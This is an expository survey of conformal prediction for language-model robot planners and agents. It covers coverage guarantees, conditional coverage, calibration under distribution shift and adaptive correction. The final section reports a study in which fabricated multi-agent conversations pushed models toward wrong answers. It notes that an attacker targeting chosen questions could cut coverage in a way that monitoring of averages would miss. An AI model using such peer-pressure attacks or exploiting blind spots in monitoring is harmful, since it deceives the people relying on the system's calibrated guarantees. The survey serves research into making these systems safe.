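Plan success and task success are close here because the arm failed only once in KnowNo's trials and twice in Simple Set's. The researchers made execution easier by putting clear tape on items such as the donut, so that the suction gripper could hold them, and by not placing together items that the object detector confused, such as peanut butter and a meat patty. The trials are therefore a fair test of the planner's calibration, but not of how the robot would handle food that had not been prepared or arranged this way.

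### Teams of robots

A team of robots makes many more decisions than a single robot. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) treats the team's plan as one long sequence of decisions. In its system, S-ATLAS, the robots choose in turn at each time step, and each prompt includes what the earlier robots have chosen. Three robots make 27 decisions over nine time steps. A plan's score is the lowest confidence among all its decisions, and the guarantee covers the team's entire mission, assuming the robots can carry it out.

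Choosing an action for one robot at a time keeps each question short, and the prediction set also shows which robot needs help. Treating the team as one robot and choosing a joint action for everyone would leave far too many actions to score. With 28 possible decisions per robot, two robots have 784 joint actions and fifteen have about 5 × 10²¹. Wang and colleagues tried having GPT-3.5 write four joint actions instead, as KnowNo does for a single robot. The list contained a valid action at 95% of steps for one robot, but at only 48% for three robots and 20% for ten. Letting the model write up to ten options for three robots did not help.

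The researchers tested S-ATLAS with GPT-3.5 on 110 simulated household missions for teams of 1, 3, 10 or 15 robots. A typical mission was to take several objects to the table or the sink while one robot kept away from a knife. The researchers drew 30 calibration sequences for each test mission and repeated the whole procedure 50 times. The plans succeeded in 94.59% of cases at a target of 90%, with help on 4.44% of decisions, and in 96.57% at a target of 95%, with help on 8.1%. With Llama 2-7b, a much smaller model, help rose to 25% and 40% of decisions, respectively.

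These help rates are far below the sorting robot's 58%, but the two figures count different things. The missions averaged about 29 decisions, including many in which a robot with nothing left to do had to choose to stay idle. A rate of 4.44% therefore comes to a little more than one question per mission. GPT-3.5 also planned about 88% of the missions correctly without any help, judging from the results for each team size, so it needed little help to reach the 90% target.

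With two robots, the researchers could compare S-ATLAS directly with the method that scores every joint action. Using Llama 3-8b and a target of 90%, S-ATLAS needed help on 8% of decisions and the joint method on 30%. Each joint decision covers both robots, so the fairest comparison might double the S-ATLAS figure to 16%, which is still well below 30%. S-ATLAS also produced a plan in 4 minutes, while the joint method took 24.

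In S-ATLAS, an uncertain robot can also have the team choose again in a different order before asking a person. The main tests did not use this feature. In one mission, a water bottle was inside a closed fridge, and the first robot could not decide between going to the bottle and going to the fridge. When the second robot went first, only the fridge remained in its set. Reordering resolved two of the five cases the researchers tried. Wang and colleagues argue that this preserves the guarantee because the order also varies in the calibration data. But a team that keeps reordering until every set has one option favours orders in which the model is confident, whether or not it is right. Random orders in the calibration data do not reproduce that selection, so the guarantee is better supported when the robots ask a person without reordering first.

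Calibration in a team of robots can cover individual messages rather than the whole mission. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*CommCP*, 2026) use conformal prediction to filter the messages that household robots send each other about objects they have seen. They argue that the cases are independent because each robot judges only its current view and ignores past frames. This assumption may be reasonable for deciding whether one message is relevant, but the method doesn't guarantee that the team completes its task.

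### Finding the way through a building

The same idea works outside language-model planners. In vision-and-language navigation, an agent follows written directions through a building, choosing at each point between neighbouring viewpoints and stopping. The routes vary in length, and so does the number of choices at each point. Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026), in *ENCP*, calibrate on one score per episode, taken from its worst step, and adjust the score for how confident the agent is at that step. In the simplest version, the nonconformity score of an action is

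(1 − confidence in the action) / (2 − highest confidence at that step)

The denominator is close to 1 when the agent strongly prefers one action and grows when it has no clear preference. If the calibrated threshold is 0.4, an agent whose best action has a confidence of 0.9 keeps only actions with a confidence of at least 0.56. If its best action has a confidence of only 0.4, the cut-off falls to 0.36. KnowNo uses the same cut-off in both situations. The adjustment affects which steps get larger sets, but the guarantee comes from taking one score per episode.

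Feliren and colleagues first checked the guarantee where its assumption holds, by splitting the same pool of episodes at random 300 times. On average, the share of episodes with the correct action in every set was within 0.2 percentage points of the target. They then calibrated on buildings the agents had seen in training and tested on new ones, where the assumption fails. This share fell below the target in most of these tests.

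The comparison with step-by-step calibration used the new buildings too, but with a more lenient measure: the average share of steps at which the set contained the correct action. For DUET, one of the four agents, the results on the standard Room-to-Room routes were:

| Target | Steps covered, calibrating on steps | Average set | Steps covered, ENCP | Average set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85.4% | 2.6 actions | 96.5% | 6.7 actions |
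| 80% | 72.9% | 1.4 actions | 93.6% | 6.1 actions |
| 70% | 60.8% | 1.0 action | 89.7% | 5.2 actions |

Feliren and colleagues attribute the shortfall on the left to the dependence between steps, but the change of buildings probably explains much of it. In a variant at the 70% target, the sets contained only the agent's top choice. That could happen only if the top choice was correct at 70% or more of the calibration steps, yet in the new buildings it was correct at about 62%. ENCP can tolerate a drop like this because it is calibrated to cover whole episodes, a harder goal that makes its sets much larger. The comparison also changes both the calibration unit and the adjustment for confidence, so it does not show how much the adjustment contributes.

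KnowNo's rule is to ask for help whenever the prediction set contains more than one action, so an agent whose sets contain five or six actions would ask constantly. Feliren and colleagues therefore had the agent ask only when the set exceeded a chosen size and otherwise act on its top choice. They simulated a helper who always knew the right action. Without help, DUET reached its goal in 71.2% of episodes. Asking when the set had more than eight actions raised this to 91.1%, with an ask rate of 32.3%. Asking when it had more than one raised it to 98.8%, with an ask rate of 68.7%.

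The coverage guarantee does not extend to these assisted runs. ENCP's calibration used routes the agents took by themselves, and each answer from the helper leads the agent to places it might not otherwise have reached. KnowNo's calibration, by contrast, assumes that every earlier action was correct, so a correct answer keeps the robot on the path the guarantee covers. The size limit is also a problem because an agent that acts with eight actions still in the set may well choose a wrong one, even though the set contains the right one.

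## Over which cases does the guarantee average?

Every coverage rate is an average over some collection of cases. Suppose the maker of a household robot calibrates its planner with ε = 0.15 and tells a customer that the robot will keep the correct action among its options 85% of the time. This could mean at least four things:

- Marginal coverage averages over new scenarios and over calibration sets. If many makers each drew their own 400 scenarios, calibrated a robot and tried it on one new task, at least 85% of those robots would be expected to keep the correct option.
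- Coverage for one calibration set averages over the new scenarios that a single robot will meet, with its cut-off already fixed.
- Coverage within a group averages over scenarios of one kind, such as tasks that involve a hot stove.
- Coverage for one input concerns a single prompt, such as the instruction about the bowl in a kitchen with one plastic and one metal bowl. Only the goal the person has in mind still varies.

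KnowNo guarantees marginal coverage and, through Proposition 1, coverage for one calibration set with probability 1 − δ. Neither guarantee extends to a single prompt or a group of scenarios, but a customer standing in front of the microwave probably expects a guarantee for the single prompt, or at least for tasks of that kind.

### One calibration set

Ren and colleagues use a result from Vovk (2012), *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, to protect against an unlucky calibration set. The calculation below uses their 400 scenarios and δ = 0.01, with a target of 85%.

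Conformal prediction uses only the ranks of the scores, so one can replace each score with the share of all possible scenarios that score lower. These shares behave like random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the threshold is the k-th smallest of the 400 calibration scores, the robot's true coverage is the k-th smallest of 400 such numbers. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, if no two scores are equal, this coverage follows a Beta distribution, here with parameters k and 401 − k.

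Coverage falls below 85% exactly when at most 400 − k of the 400 numbers land above 0.85. Each number does so with probability 0.15, so the chance of a bad calibration set is a binomial sum:

P(coverage < 0.85) = Σ C(400, j) × 0.15^j × 0.85^(400−j), for j from 0 to 400 − k

The usual rule would take the 341st smallest score, since 401 × 0.85 rounds up to 341. The table compares it with two stricter choices:

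| Score used as the threshold | Error level | Average coverage | Chance that coverage is below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 341st | 60/401 = 0.150 | 85.0% | 48% |
| 356th | 45/401 = 0.112 | 88.8% | 1.25% |
| 357th | 44/401 = 0.110 | 89.0% | 0.84% |

To be 99% sure of an error rate of at most 0.15, the maker has to set the threshold at the 357th score or higher, which means calibrating at an error level of 44/401, or 0.1097. With the usual threshold, nearly half of all makers would get a robot with coverage below the 85% target, though only one in a hundred would get coverage below about 81%.

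Vovk also gives a simpler formula, which subtracts √(ln(1/δ)/2N) from the error level. Here the amount subtracted is 0.076, so the maker would calibrate at 0.074 and the robot would ask more questions than necessary. Collecting more data also narrows the margin. With 1,600 scenarios, the exact calculation allows an error level of about 0.129.

### What an average can hide

Suppose a robot has 95% coverage overall and one task in ten is hazardous. Coverage could then be 99% on the ordinary tasks and 59% on the hazardous ones:

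0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.59 = 0.95

In 1,000 tasks, the robot would omit the correct option from its prediction set in 9 of the 900 ordinary tasks and 41 of the 100 hazardous ones. The guarantee would still hold if all 50 misses fell on hazardous tasks, where coverage would then be 50%. In general, coverage can be as low as 1 − ε/p in a group that makes up a share p of scenarios. With ε = 0.15, a planner can meet its target and still omit the correct option every time in a group that makes up 15% of scenarios or less.

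These numbers are invented, and nothing in the method makes misses more likely in hazardous tasks. Misses are concentrated in tasks where the planner gives the correct option little confidence, which may or may not be the hazardous ones. But if hazardous tasks are rare, they contribute few of the calibration scores, so even very poor scores on them hardly change the shared cut-off.

Statisticians have long worried about this in medicine. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients but could be wrong for every patient under 25, if they are right often enough for older ones. Vovk gives the example of a predictor that errs for 10% of men and no women. Both groups could object to calling 5% the probability of error.

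In KnowNo's block-and-bowl simulation, Ren and colleagues treated the attribute, numeric and spatial instructions as separate distributions, so the 85% target applied to each. In the office kitchen, plain, ambiguous and potentially unsafe requests shared one distribution and one cut-off, so the guarantee applies to the mixture as a whole and not specifically to requests about bowls and microwaves.

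### Errors among the actions taken without asking

The coverage guarantee puts only a loose limit on how often the robot is wrong when it acts alone. Every such error is also a coverage miss, so errors of this kind occur in at most a share ε of all tasks. Dividing by the share of tasks in which the robot acts alone gives the error rate among those actions:

P(wrong | acts alone) = P(wrong and acts alone) / P(acts alone) ≤ ε / P(acts alone)

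The kitchen robot did 33% of tasks alone. With ε = 0.15, the guarantee allows up to 0.15/0.33, or about 45%, of its unassisted actions to be wrong. This is slightly higher than the maximum of four in ten implied by its observed failures.

The 45% is a worst case, not a measurement. It would mean the planner's top-ranked option was right in only 55% of the cases where it was the only one left, compared with 62% across all tasks when the robot never asked for help. A planner whose confidence is at all informative should do better than that.

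Asking for help more often weakens the bound on errors in unassisted actions. For the attribute instructions in simulation, where KnowNo asked 18% of the time, at most 18% of unassisted actions could be wrong. For the two-armed robot, which asked 92% of the time, the formula gives a number above one, so the guarantee doesn't limit how often the robot could be wrong in the 8% of cases where it acted without help.

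If there are only two possible answers, the bound becomes an exact formula. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, study classifiers that answer only when the prediction set contains a single label. A set with both labels is always right and an empty set is always wrong, so the errors left over must belong to the single-label sets:

error rate of single-label sets = (ε − share of empty sets) / share of single-label sets

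For instance, with ε = 0.05, 1% empty sets and 50% single-label sets, 8% of the single-label answers are wrong. The formula assumes that the overall error rate is exactly ε. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues point out that earlier papers used several conflicting formulas, and that even the best of them is only approximate for a predictor calibrated once. The corrected version also needs a δ, for the same reason as Proposition 1. For a planner with five options, only the inequality holds, because a set of two, three or four options can also miss the correct one.

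Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, cite an earlier drug-discovery analysis by Jin and Emmanuel Candès. (This Ren is the statistician Zhimei Ren, not the first author of the KnowNo paper.) With a nominal error level of 1%, more than 30% of the prediction sets that contained only the label "active" were wrong. The error level was correct on average over all compounds, but a chemist would follow up only the compounds with these "active" sets.

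The same distinction matters for current language models. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to translate a robot's instructions into formal logic, then accepts or withholds each translation. Its guarantee limits the share of all instructions whose translations are both wrong and accepted. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, given twenty examples in its prompt, got 42% to 55% of translations wrong, depending on difficulty. With a limit of 10% and one threshold for all levels of difficulty, the system accepted about 35% of translations, so up to 29% of the accepted ones (0.10/0.347) could be wrong without breaking the limit. This may well be better than executing every translation, but a user who read "10%" as the error rate of accepted translations could be off by a factor of nearly three.

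### Why no method covers every single input

Ideally, coverage would be 85% for each prompt separately. Vovk proved in 2012 that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman proved a closely related result.

The argument relies on the fact that a finite sample reveals little about any one input. Suppose a scene is so rare that it almost certainly does not appear in the calibration set. Two possible worlds can then differ only in the correct action for this scene and those very close to it, and the calibration data will look the same in both. A method that guarantees coverage in every possible world must include the correct action from each. The same reasoning applies to every other action, so each one must be in the set with probability at least 1 − ε.

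With five options and ε = 0.15, the average set would contain at least 0.85 × 5 = 4.25 options. A set with one option leaves out four, but sets can leave out at most 0.75 on average, so the robot could act alone at most 19% of the time. It could not use the planner's confidence to decide when to do so. When the answer is a number instead of an option, the prediction intervals have infinite expected length.

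Strictly, the theorem applies to inputs that each have probability zero, such as exact measurements on a continuous scale. A prompt is a finite text, so any prompt that can occur has some positive probability. If a robot hears "bring me a Coke" in front of the same counter every day, its maker can calibrate on that prompt alone. But most full prompts, with their lists of objects, are unlikely to recur, and the argument applies almost unchanged to very rare inputs.

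Barber and colleagues asked whether it would help to weaken the goal from covering every input to covering every possible group that makes up at least a tenth of scenarios. A crude way to do this is to lower the overall error rate. If that rate is at most 0.015, the error rate in any such group is at most 0.15, because even if all the misses fell in that group, they would make up at most 0.015/0.1 of it. Their main theorem shows that, for numerical predictions, no method does essentially better than this. Achieving 85% coverage in every such group requires 98.5% coverage overall. With 400 calibration scenarios and δ = 0.01, that would require setting the threshold to the highest of the 400 scores.

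A guarantee for every possible group of scenarios is difficult to achieve because one of those groups consists of exactly the scenarios where the planner does badly, and no one can identify that group beforehand. Progress depends on limiting the guarantee to a smaller set of groups.

Barber and colleagues measure the richness of a collection of groups by its VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the groups can divide in every possible way. When this dimension is small compared with the amount of data, they can build prediction intervals that are nearly as short as possible. When it is at least about twice the number of data points, the crude method is again essentially the best available. Requiring coverage among all scenarios similar to the present one is a natural choice, but it can make the collection too rich. If software describes each scenario with 1,000 numbers and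 counts scenarios within some distance of the present one as similar, the VC dimension is 1,001. With 400 scenarios, that is more than twice the number of data points, so the crude method is essentially the best available.

### A separate cut-off for each group

If the maker can name a few groups in advance, Vovk's method is a simple remedy. It sorts the calibration scenarios into those groups and applies the usual procedure within each. A new hazardous task is then compared only with earlier hazardous tasks, and the rank argument holds within that group. Researchers testing a language model on exam questions in 16 subjects did the same, calibrating each subject separately.

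The categories may also depend on the correct answer. For instance, a maker could require 95% coverage whenever the correct action is to leave an object alone. The robot doesn't know the correct action, so it tests each option against the cut-off for that option's category. The maker can also set different error levels for different categories, which is one way to treat some mistakes as worse than others.

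The drawback is that each category needs its own calibration data. If a tenth of the 400 scenarios are hazardous, only 40 scores remain to set that cut-off. For marginal coverage of 85% within the group, the rule takes the 35th smallest score. To be 99% confident that this particular calibration set gives at least 85% coverage, the maker has to use the highest of the 40 scores, because even the 39th is too low. The highest score corresponds to average coverage of 97.6%, and the robot will probably ask about most hazardous tasks. With fewer than 29 scenarios in the group, no finite threshold would give 99% confidence.

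A maker would need a random sample of about 4,000 scenarios to get 400 hazardous ones. Collecting hazardous scenarios on purpose takes less work, and it is allowed because each cut-off depends only on its own group. The collected scenarios must still resemble the hazardous ones the robot will meet. At the labelling speed that Ren and colleagues report, labelling 400 scenarios for each of ten groups would take about 15 hours for one-step tasks and 40 hours for multi-step tasks.

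Wang and colleagues tested this kind of calibration on the GPT-5.2 translator. They divided the instructions into three levels of difficulty, with 200 calibration examples each, and averaged the results over 100 random splits. With a limit of 10%, the system accepted wrong translations for 6.9%, 9.7% and 9.4% of instructions at the three levels. With a limit of 5%, it withheld every translation at the easiest level. Several wrong translations there shared the best score with correct ones, so no threshold could accept the correct ones without exceeding the limit. The smallest limit the method can certify is (L + 1)/(n + 1), where L is the number of errors at the best score and n is the number of calibration examples. A smaller group raises this minimum unless it has fewer errors at that score.

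Their guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets. The average over the 100 splits stayed close to or below the limit, but individual splits could exceed it, so a maker who calibrates only once could end up above the limit.

### When groups overlap

A single task can be hazardous, take place near a child and involve an unfamiliar object. Separate cut-offs require categories that do not overlap, so each combination of features would need its own category. Ten yes-or-no features produce 1,024 combinations, most of which would have no calibration scenarios.

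Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, avoid this by letting the threshold vary as a sum:

threshold = base + adjustment for hazard + adjustment for a child nearby + …

Quantile regression fits the adjustments so that a chosen share of scores, here 85%, falls below the threshold. Each score above the threshold adds a penalty of 0.85 times its distance from the threshold, and each score below adds 0.15 times its distance. At the best fit, no small change to a named group's adjustment would reduce the total penalty, so about 85% of the scores in each group are below the threshold.

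Gibbs and colleagues include the new scenario in the fit, because adjustments that suit 400 calibration scenarios may not suit the next one. For each candidate option, a planner would add that option's nonconformity score to the calibration data, refit, and keep the option if its score does not exceed the fitted threshold. The new scenario then has the same role in the fit as the calibration scenarios, as in the rank argument. In simulations, fitting to the calibration data alone noticeably undercovered when there was one adjustment for every 10 to 20 data points.

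The guarantee holds for every named group at once, however much they overlap. For a small group, the price is possible excess coverage. If no scores tie, coverage in a group exceeds its target by at most

number of groups / ((n + 1) × share of scenarios in the group)

With 400 scenarios and five groups, the excess is at most about 12 percentage points for a group that makes up a tenth of scenarios. Coverage could then be as high as 97% when the target is 85%, and the planner would ask more questions than the user wanted. With 4,000 scenarios, the excess is at most about 1.2 points. A randomised version of the method removes the excess, but the planner could then ask for help in one scenario and not in an identical one.

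This method's guarantee also averages over the draw of the calibration set. In the simulations, coverage stayed close to its target across calibration sets, but the method has no equivalent of the δ in Proposition 1. The guarantee also applies only to groups that someone has specified. Gibbs and colleagues extend the method to much richer collections of groups, where exact coverage is impossible, and estimate how far coverage will fall short in each case.

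### Calibrating on the cases the robot acts on

The tasks in which the robot acts alone also form a group, but calibrating on this group is complicated because the cut-off that calibration sets determines which tasks belong to it.

One solution is to train the rule that decides when to ask, and only then calibrate. *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* (2022) proposes a separate rule that passes hard cases to an expert. The remaining calibration cases set the cut-off, and coverage holds among the new cases that the rule does not pass to the expert. The motivation was an image classifier with 100 categories, whose prediction sets contained more than 15 labels for a fifth of the images.

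For a robot, the number of calibration scenarios that remain depends on how often the rule sends a task to a person. If the rule did this as often as KnowNo asked for help in the kitchen, 132 of 400 scenarios would remain. With δ = 0.01 and a target of 85%, the maker would then have to calibrate for about 92% coverage, instead of 89% with all 400.

Jin and Ren's method, JOMI, allows the selection to depend on the calibration data. It checks whether each calibration scenario would have been selected if it had been the new scenario. Those that would have been selected form a reference set, from which JOMI computes a new threshold. For KnowNo, the rule could be to select scenarios whose prediction set contains one option. With five options and 400 calibration scenarios, JOMI must apply that rule about 2,000 times for each new task, but it needs no further queries to the language model.

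Among the selected tasks, the new set contains the correct option at the chosen rate, but it may also contain other options, in which case the robot has to ask. If the robot acts only when the new set also has a single option, this is a second selection, which the guarantee does not cover. The error rate among the remaining actions is then at most ε divided by the share of selected tasks whose new set has one option. If that share is 90%, an ε of 0.15 gives a bound of about 17%, which is much better than 45%.

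A maker who only wants to know how often the robot is wrong when it acts alone can also measure that rate. The maker fixes the cut-off, runs the robot on fresh scenarios, and has someone check each unassisted action. If 5 of 132 such actions were wrong, the maker could be 99% confident that the true error rate is below about 10%. This requires a second set of labelled scenarios, and the result is again an average over all unassisted actions, hazardous or not.

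## What happens when deployment differs from the calibration data?

The coverage guarantee requires new cases to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, and a robot in use can break this condition in several ways:

- The maker sells it for a new home or application. A planner calibrated in an office kitchen then reads about tools and workbenches that none of its calibration prompts mentioned.
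- Other people use it. The prompt may be identical, but one household means Red Bull by "something with a kick" and another always means jalapeño chips.
- The maker changes the model or the prompt. The scenarios stay the same, but the confidence scores move, so the old cut-off no longer fits them.
- Someone who has watched the robot deliberately gives it the instructions it handles worst.
- The robot's own actions alter what it meets next. Yuan and colleagues deal with this as KnowNo does, by calibrating on whole tasks.

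A shift can also raise coverage, if the new tasks happen to be easier. The loss when they are harder depends on how common they are. If a share s of deployed scenarios is of a new kind, then

overall coverage = (1 − s) × coverage on familiar tasks + s × coverage on new tasks

If 20% of deployment tasks are new, and the robot's prediction sets contain the correct option in 85% of familiar tasks but in none of the new ones, overall coverage is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.68. The sets then miss the correct option in 32% of tasks instead of 15%. Even perfect coverage on the familiar tasks would raise overall coverage to only 80%, still below the 85% guarantee.

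Zero coverage on the new tasks is the worst case. If coverage on them were 60%, total coverage would be 80%. In either case, the prediction sets may not reveal the problem. If the planner is confidently wrong about a new kind of task, its set contains only the wrong option, and the robot acts without asking for help.

### Weighting the calibration cases

One repair is to make the calibration set resemble the deployed tasks by counting some of its scenarios more than others. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each calibration case a weight equal to a likelihood ratio:

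w = probability of this input in deployment / probability of this input in calibration

Each case's share is then its weight w divided by the sum of all the weights, including the new case's. The threshold is the smallest score for which the calibration cases with that score or lower have shares that add up to at least 1 − ε. If all the weights are equal, this is the usual rule.

Suppose 40 of 400 calibration scenarios (10%) are hazardous, but 30% of deployment tasks will be. Each hazardous scenario gets a weight of 0.3/0.1 = 3, and each ordinary one gets 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. Hazardous scenarios then carry 30% of the calibration weight used to set the cut-off, which matches their share of deployment tasks.

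Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from wing sections, each described by five numbers. They made a shifted test set by sampling some measurements more often than others, and repeated the experiment 5,000 times with a target of 90%:

| Test data | Method | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | Ordinary | 90.2% |
| Shifted | Ordinary | 82.2% |
| Shifted | Weighted, true ratio | 90.8% |
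| Shifted | Weighted, estimated ratio | 91.0% |

To estimate the ratio, the researchers trained a classifier to tell calibration inputs from deployment inputs and used its predicted odds. This needs no labelled answers, so a robot's maker could do it with prompts collected from customers. But if a classifier separates two kinds of kitchen perfectly, its odds are infinite. Even with five numbers per case, one of the two classifiers gave a probability of 0 or 1 in about 2% of cases, and the researchers had to cap its estimates. Full prompts are much harder to compare. If only the mix of task types has changed, the maker can use the ratio of each type's frequency in deployment to its frequency in calibration, as in the example with hazardous tasks.

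The method assumes that a given input has the same distribution of correct answers in deployment as in calibration, so it does not cover the household that means something else by "a kick". It also requires that every kind of deployed input can occur in calibration. For the 20% of tasks that are entirely new, the denominator of the ratio is zero, and reweighting the old scenarios cannot make up for the missing ones.

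Weighting also makes the threshold less precise, because it depends more on fewer cases. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw², which gives about 277 instead of 400 in the hazardous-task example. Guarantees for one particular calibration set can weaken more. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which one group of cases has a weight of 21 and all others have a weight of about 0.99. Any bound that scales with the largest weight is then as loose as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller, although the group makes up less than 0.1% of the set.

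### Correcting the error level after each miss

If nobody can describe the shift in advance, the robot can adjust as it goes. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, change the error level after every case. Writing εₜ for the level used on task t, the update is

εₜ₊₁ = εₜ + γ(ε − missₜ)

where missₜ is 1 if the set left out the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With ε = 0.15 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the level by 0.00425 and makes later sets larger. A covered task raises it by 0.00075. The movements balance when 15% of tasks are misses.

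The proof makes no assumption about where the tasks come from. Adding up the updates over T tasks gives

average miss rate = ε + (ε₁ − εₜ₊₁ at t = T) / (γT)

The level cannot drift far because the set contains every option when the level is below zero, which rules out a miss, and no options when it is above one, which guarantees a miss. The numerator is therefore bounded, while the denominator grows with the number of tasks, T. With these settings and a starting level of 0.15, the average miss rate is within 171/T of the target. The guarantee still allows a miss rate as high as 32% after 1,000 tasks, but is within two percentage points of the target after 10,000. A step size of 0.05 gives a guarantee that tight after 1,000 tasks, but makes set sizes fluctuate more.

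Gibbs and Candès tried the adaptive method on daily forecasts of stock volatility. With a fixed error level, coverage over two-year windows strayed far from 90% for some stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive method, it stayed about as close to 90% as chance variation would allow. They show results for four stocks, chosen because the fixed method clearly failed on them, but they report that the adaptive method did well on all 12 they examined.

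However, this holds only as a long-run average, which *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes as a weaker guarantee. As with ordinary marginal coverage, a robot could meet it with a mix of full and empty prediction sets, and the misses could all occur on hazardous tasks.

The update also requires feedback on whether each set contained the correct option. With stock prices, this feedback arrives every day. KnowNo's robot gets it from the person's answer when it asks for help, but may never get it when it acts alone.

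Suppose nobody complains about the robot's unassisted actions, and the robot counts them all as successes. The update then moves the recorded miss rate toward 15%, but this rate excludes the unreported errors. Counting those errors as successes also raises the error level, which shrinks the prediction sets and can lead the robot to act alone more often. If the robot updates only after asking for help, the long-run average covers only the tasks where it asked. The maker would need someone to check at least a random sample of the unassisted actions, which takes up some of the time that acting alone was meant to save.

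### Limiting the loss when the shift is small

A maker without feedback or a likelihood ratio can still bound how much coverage a shift costs. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, use weights between 0 and 1 that the maker fixes in advance, with higher weights for the cases most likely to resemble the new one. If the cases are independent, then

loss of coverage ≤ 2 × Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

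Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distributions of calibration case i and the new case, which is the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any event. The formula holds for any kind of shift, including one where users mean something else by the same words.

The bound is most useful when conditions change gradually. Suppose a robot has 400 past tasks, and a task's distance from present conditions grows by 0.0005 with each step back in the sequence. With equal weights, the bound on the loss of coverage is 20 percentage points. If each task instead has 99% of the weight of the one after it, the bound falls to about 9 points. This again shrinks the effective sample, since the 400 weights now add up to only about 97. Setting every weight to zero removes the loss entirely, but every prediction set then includes every option.

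The formula helps little when the change is sudden. If 20% of tasks are entirely new, d is 0.2 for every calibration case, and the bound guarantees only about 45% coverage, compared with the 68% calculated above. Barber and colleagues also prove a tighter version that compares only the nonconformity scores, and *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) generally improves on that version with a less demanding measure of distance. But a maker can't calculate any of these bounds without knowing how far the new tasks differ from the old ones, so in practice the bounds are mainly useful for choosing weights.

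### When the agent causes the shift

An agent that changes its behaviour also changes the data it will produce. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, deal with this by applying the online correction to the decision itself instead of a prediction set. A number λ controls how aggressively the agent acts, and after each step the agent observes its loss, between 0 and 1, and updates λ:

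λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ε − lossₜ)

A high loss makes the next decision more cautious. The average loss after t steps is at most ε + ((λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K)/t, whatever the sequence of events. The bound requires a setting, λ_safe, cautious enough to bring the average loss down to ε or less within K steps. Allowing K steps matters because a moving robot may not be able to get out of the way in one step. A planner that can always ask a reliable person could use asking every time as its safe setting.

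In one experiment, a simulated robot crossed a square among pedestrians whose movements came from recorded drone video. The controller adjusted the penalty for coming near people to try to keep an average distance of at least two metres. The robot crossed faster than with adaptive conformal prediction and avoided collisions if the step size for adjusting the penalty was large enough. With a step size near zero, it adapted too slowly and collided with people.

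An average distance of two metres does not rule out a collision. Recorded pedestrians also cannot react to a robot, so the test did not measure how the robot's behaviour affects theirs. Feedback is easier to get here than in KnowNo's kitchen, though, because a robot can measure its distance to people without asking anyone. The agent still has to observe the true outcome, but it can do so after a delay, as *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024) notes.

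Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, set the limit before the agent acts. They start from a safe policy, whose risk is already acceptable, and a new policy trained to perform better. A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in a given situation. The method caps how much more likely the new policy can make any action:

combined policy ∝ min(new policy, β × safe policy)

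For example, suppose the safe policy asks for help with probability 0.70, takes action A with probability 0.25 and takes action B with probability 0.05. Under the new policy, these probabilities are 0.10, 0.50 and 0.40. With β = 2, the cap cuts B to 0.10 and leaves the others unchanged. After rescaling, the robot asks for help with probability 0.14, takes A with 0.71 and takes B with 0.14. B is still more likely than under the safe policy, but much less likely than under the new one.

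Calibration sets β using the safe policy's past actions and their losses. It estimates the risk at each β by weighting each loss by a likelihood ratio, as in Tibshirani and colleagues' method, and adding a worst-case loss for the next action. It raises β from a low value and stops before the estimate first exceeds the user's limit. Simply choosing the least cautious policy with an estimate within the limit would favour policies whose risk happened to be underestimated.

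Getting these ratios is the hardest part of ordinary weighting, but here the agent can calculate them because it knows the probability that each policy gives to each action. With these weights, expected loss can exceed its limit by at most a term that is small if replacing one calibration case would hardly change β. The proof assumes exact weights, but Prinster and colleagues approximate them in practice because the exact ones take too long to compute.

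In a test on designing synthetic sequences that mimic biological molecules, more than 80% of the uncontrolled policy's proposals were soon infeasible. The method controlled this rate. When the limit on infeasible proposals was fairly loose, above 60%, the method also found slightly better sequences than the uncontrolled policy, probably because it wasted fewer trials.

The guarantee assumes that the distribution of situations the agent faces stays the same, so it covers a change in the robot's behavior but not a change in the home where it works. If the robot's actions leave the kitchen in a state the safe policy never produced, the maker may have to recalibrate.

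### When other agents influence the planner

Coverage can also fail when the task stays the same. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) calibrated four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone. They then tested the models on the same kind of questions, adding a made-up conversation in which other agents gave their answers. With a target of 90%, coverage fell to 74% when all the other agents agreed on a wrong answer and rose to about 94% when they disagreed or agreed on the right one.

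Coverage fell by more than the average on questions where the correct answer had only just passed the cut-off, from 87% to 47% for the four models' combined prediction. An attacker could also pick out vulnerable questions without knowing the answers. Pressure on a chosen tenth of the questions cut coverage on those questions from 92% to 52%, but overall coverage fell only from 90% to 86%, a drop that someone monitoring the average could easily overlook.

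Hu and Su also tested a rule like KnowNo's for deciding when to ask a person. In 12% of the questions where the other agents had changed the combined prediction from right to wrong, or about eight questions per test, the prediction set contained only the wrong answer, so the system would have acted on it without asking. The share was 71% for Qwen2.5-32B, which was the largest model they tried and the most confident when answering alone.

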